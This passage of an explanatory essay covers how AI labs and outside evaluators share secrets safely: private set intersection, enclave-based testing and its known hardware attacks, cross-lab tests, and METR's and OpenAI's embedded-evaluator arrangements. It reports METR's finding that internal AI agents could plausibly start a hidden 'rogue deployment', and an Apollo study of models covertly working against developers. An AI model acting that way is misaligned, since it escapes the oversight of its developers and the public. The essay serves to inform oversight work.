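A better method gives each laboratory its own secret. In this toy case, software has converted each suspicious account's payment details into a number. Laboratory A has 2, 3 and 16, and laboratory B has 42, 3 and 14. A chooses the secret power 3, and B chooses 7. Each laboratory raises its numbers to its secret power, divides by 47, and keeps the remainder. A's second number, for example, becomes 3³ = 27. The laboratories exchange the results, and each repeats the calculation on the numbers it receives, using its own secret power.

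| Stage | A's list | B's list |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, which stay private | 2, 3, 16 | 42, 3, 14 |
| After the owner's secret power | 8, 27, 7 | 36, 25, 24 |
| After the other laboratory's secret power | 12, 21, 9 | 32, 21, 6 |

Raising a number to the power 3 and then 7 gives the same result as raising it to 7 and then 3, so an account on both lists ends up as the same number, here 21. B returns A's numbers in their original order, so A can see that its second account matched. B shuffles its own list before sending it, so A can't tell anything from the position of B's other numbers. A then tells B which account they have in common.

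With numbers this small, A could find B's secret by trying every power. Real systems use numbers so large that this would take impractically long. Guessing an account doesn't help either, because A can't apply B's secret power to the guess without B's help.

Private set intersection on lists of a million entries takes minutes on ordinary machines. Google has used related methods to warn people about stolen passwords without learning the passwords. No laboratory appears to have announced using private set intersection for suspicious accounts, though accounts suspected of distillation are an obvious case for it.

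Each laboratory also learns the length of the other's list. The method finds only exact matches, so if a distiller uses a different email address at each laboratory, the laboratories have to compare something it reuses, such as a payment card.

The method protects customers' privacy and leaves no combined list for a hacker to steal. Its worst problem is that a member can lie about its own list. It can add a million guesses and learn which of them the other laboratory suspects. A limit on the length of each list makes this harder but doesn't stop a member that works for the distillers, which would enter only the distillers' own accounts and learn from each match that another company had noticed that account.

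### Tests inside a sealed machine

An outside test of a model usually requires one side to trust the other. The developer may train on the test questions if the tester sends them, and the weights may leak if the developer sends the tester its model. A secure enclave, a part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't read, offers a way to run the test without either side revealing its material to the other.

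The two sides first agree on a test program and what it may report. The chip loads the program into isolated memory and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies which program is running. After each side checks the attestation, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the tester sends its encrypted questions. Both can be read only inside the enclave. The program releases the agreed result, perhaps a single score, and erases the rest.

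OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, piloted this arrangement with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. The partners used public biology questions and GPT-2, an old model whose weights are public, so neither side risked a secret. For *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype that ran standard safety tests on Llama 3.1, whose weights are also public. These trials show that the procedure works, but not that a company would trust it with the weights of its best model or that a government would trust it with questions about weapons.

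Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that protected mode on NVIDIA's H100 chip slowed most ordinary queries by less than 7%. Some cryptographic methods compute directly on encrypted data and don't depend on a trusted chip, but they are still far too slow for the largest models. The bigger drawback of an enclave is that nobody can look inside when something goes wrong. If a model scores 12% because the program misread its answers, the tester may not be able to tell.

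The hardware also has known weaknesses. Foreshadow, an attack published in 2018, extracted secrets from Intel's enclaves, including attestation keys. In October 2025 another group published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The group recovered attestation keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD systems and showed that the attack could undermine NVIDIA's protected mode as well. Someone with such a key can fake the signed statement and persuade a developer to send its weights to an ordinary computer.

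TEE.fail requires physical access to a server, and chip makers generally don't claim to protect against that. Security therefore depends heavily on who owns the data centre. The tester's questions are at risk if the developer hosts the enclave, and the developer's weights are at risk if the tester does. Using a cloud company that both sides trust is safer against rivals and accidents, but a state might be able to send someone into its data centre or order the company to cooperate.

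An enclave also can't verify that the developer supplied the right model. A company could upload a more cautious version than the one it sells. The program can record a fingerprint of the weights, but this is useful evidence only if someone can compare it with the model customers are using.

### Rivals testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic took a much simpler approach in the summer of 2025, when each ran safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They used APIs, so neither had to share model weights, and each company relaxed some of the external filters that would have blocked the other's questions.

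According to VentureBeat, Anthropic also rated OpenAI's o3 as better aligned overall than its own Claude Opus 4. Because this result favored a competitor, Anthropic was probably not using the exercise as marketing. It argued that tests like these involve too many design choices for any single research team to explore fully.

The exercise protected both companies' most valuable secrets by leaving them out. Neither company shared an unreleased model, so the tests couldn't catch a danger before release. The tests also required more trust than ordinary API use, because a model without its outer filters is more useful to anyone who wants help with an attack.

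Permitted use can cause trouble even between willing partners. Early that August, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. It could keep OpenAI as a trusted tester while cutting off the suspected misuse because it controlled each account separately, which it couldn't have done if it had handed over a copy of the model.

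The binding agreement that the two companies were negotiating in autumn 2026 would be the direct successor, though it too would cover commercial models. In the meantime, METR had tried a different arrangement, in which one outsider tests the models of several rivals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) confirms that METR used the most capable internal models at all four companies, along with non-public information such as how the companies themselves used these models.

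METR wrote a separate private report for each company, according to METR's lawyers, Neal & Leroy (2026). Each company could then approve which of its non-public evidence would appear in the public report, according to METR's own posts in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. This let METR publish findings about four competitors without giving one company's confidential evidence to the other three.

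The public report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. Readers can't check all the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's statement that, except where noted in the report, the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

### One evaluator inside several laboratories

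Embedded evaluators get more access because they work inside the company. Amodei promised them in his essay of 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes their access as "comparable to an employee's" and says they can watch a model being trained, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

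Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why a few outsiders get such broad access. Some information that matters for safety would help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators review this material on behalf of the public, who can't see it, and publish their reasoned conclusions.

Embedded evaluators will also work with several AI developers at once. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic chose first, will do similar work for other developers. By mid-October METR had begun receiving employee-like access at Anthropic. A month later OpenAI announced that METR would examine its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and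 reward. METR may therefore learn how two close competitors train their models and roughly when each will release its next one.

METR has published the best available account of how an evaluator keeps such secrets separate. METR gives each unreleased model it receives from a laboratory an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone present knows which model it is, and say "the playful-panda lab" instead of naming the developer. Only the researchers on that evaluation can question the model or read its answers. They work in their own secret copy of METR's software, which their colleagues can't open.

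METR also sorts data from the companies into four categories. The most sensitive category includes model designs, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Competition lawyers worry about several of these too, so the barriers that protect a company's secrets also help prevent an evaluator from passing information between competitors.

Many of the rules concern ordinary conversation. METR's staff should avoid confirming that it has no access to a model. If METR works with four laboratories and an employee denies testing for three of them this month, the listener can infer that it is testing for the fourth. Staff also shouldn't say that no laboratory is close to performing a given task, because that would reveal something about all of them. METR also warns staff about the names of calendar events, which appear on screens outside meeting rooms, and about betting on public prediction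 markets when they may have inside knowledge. New employees practise answering awkward questions in a mock interview, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

These measures protect best against accidental leaks. Codenames don't hide much from colleagues, because only a few companies build frontier models and a model's name is easy to guess once its developer releases it. Silos do more to limit what a spy could learn by joining an evaluator, since the spy would see only one laboratory's material at a time instead of collecting secrets from four.

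Using separate teams means that fewer people can compare the laboratories. If an evaluator splits 12 qualified researchers into four teams, each laboratory gets three, and nobody notices when the same odd behaviour appears in two places. Irregular's finding about the real website depended on comparing laboratories. An evaluator therefore needs at least one person who can read summaries from every team, and that person knows more about the race between the laboratories than any of them does.

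Contracts give evaluators another reason to separate their staff. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 allow an assessor to use confidential information only for its work for OpenAI. One excerpt exempts ideas that the recipient develops independently, but only if the people who develop them have had no access to the other side's confidential information. An evaluator that designs a new test for Anthropic could much more easily show that the test didn't use OpenAI's information if it had assigned different staff to each company. Under the excerpts, the duty of secrecy ends two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets.

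OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced on 16 November, rely more on keeping the evaluators' work on the company's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists a secure on-site environment among its protocols. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's promise of access to some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and versions of models saved during training.

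| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within agreed limits |
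| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's devices, so a break-in at Transluce should expose much less than if it stored the data on its own systems. OpenAI must approve each staff member involved. It can ask Transluce to remove non-public information from the report, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside OpenAI. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

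Evidence from interviews is harder to handle, because an evaluator can't attach a conversation to a report. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's solution, under which Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from the report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

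These controls also weaken the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves the members of several teams and can choose which employees some of those teams interview. Transluce itself says that its access isn't "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

The right to approve staff gives OpenAI a second chance to spot an infiltrator whom the evaluator missed, but it would also let OpenAI reject its toughest critic and call this a security decision. The agreements address this risk partly through public disclosure. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Transluce can also take a dispute to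 the board committee. This seems a reasonable compromise for a first trial, but outsiders can't judge how often OpenAI used its powers until they see the reports.

Financial ties can also weaken the barriers between clients. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 AI researchers asked in September that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies. Accenture may find that condition hard to meet because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic is also paying Accenture directly for the evaluation work. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, though critics such as David Sacks point to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

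A laboratory may also try to buy its evaluator. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### What readers remember

All these methods control documents, data or machines, but none can make a person forget what she has learned. Suppose an evaluator reads in March that one laboratory sharply improved its model by changing the order of two training stages. In September she takes a job at a competitor. She brings no files, and the log from March records only that she did her work. But when her new colleagues argue about the order of those stages, she knows which side is right, though she may not remember where she learned it.

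Her confidentiality agreement forbids her to tell them, but the first laboratory would struggle to prove a breach. California, where several of the leading AI companies are based, generally doesn't let employers ban former staff from working for a competitor. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators include "cool off periods". A six-month wait would make knowledge of a release date useless, but a good training method may stay useful for years.

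Honest engineers at consortium members can't forget what they read in a shared report any more than a state's agent can. The consortium depends on them remembering some of it, because a jailbreak report is useful only if the people who build the defences remember how the jailbreak works. But the sender can leave out details that those people don't need. Company A in the earlier example can describe its translation jailbreak in full without mentioning that it was testing a model due for release in June.
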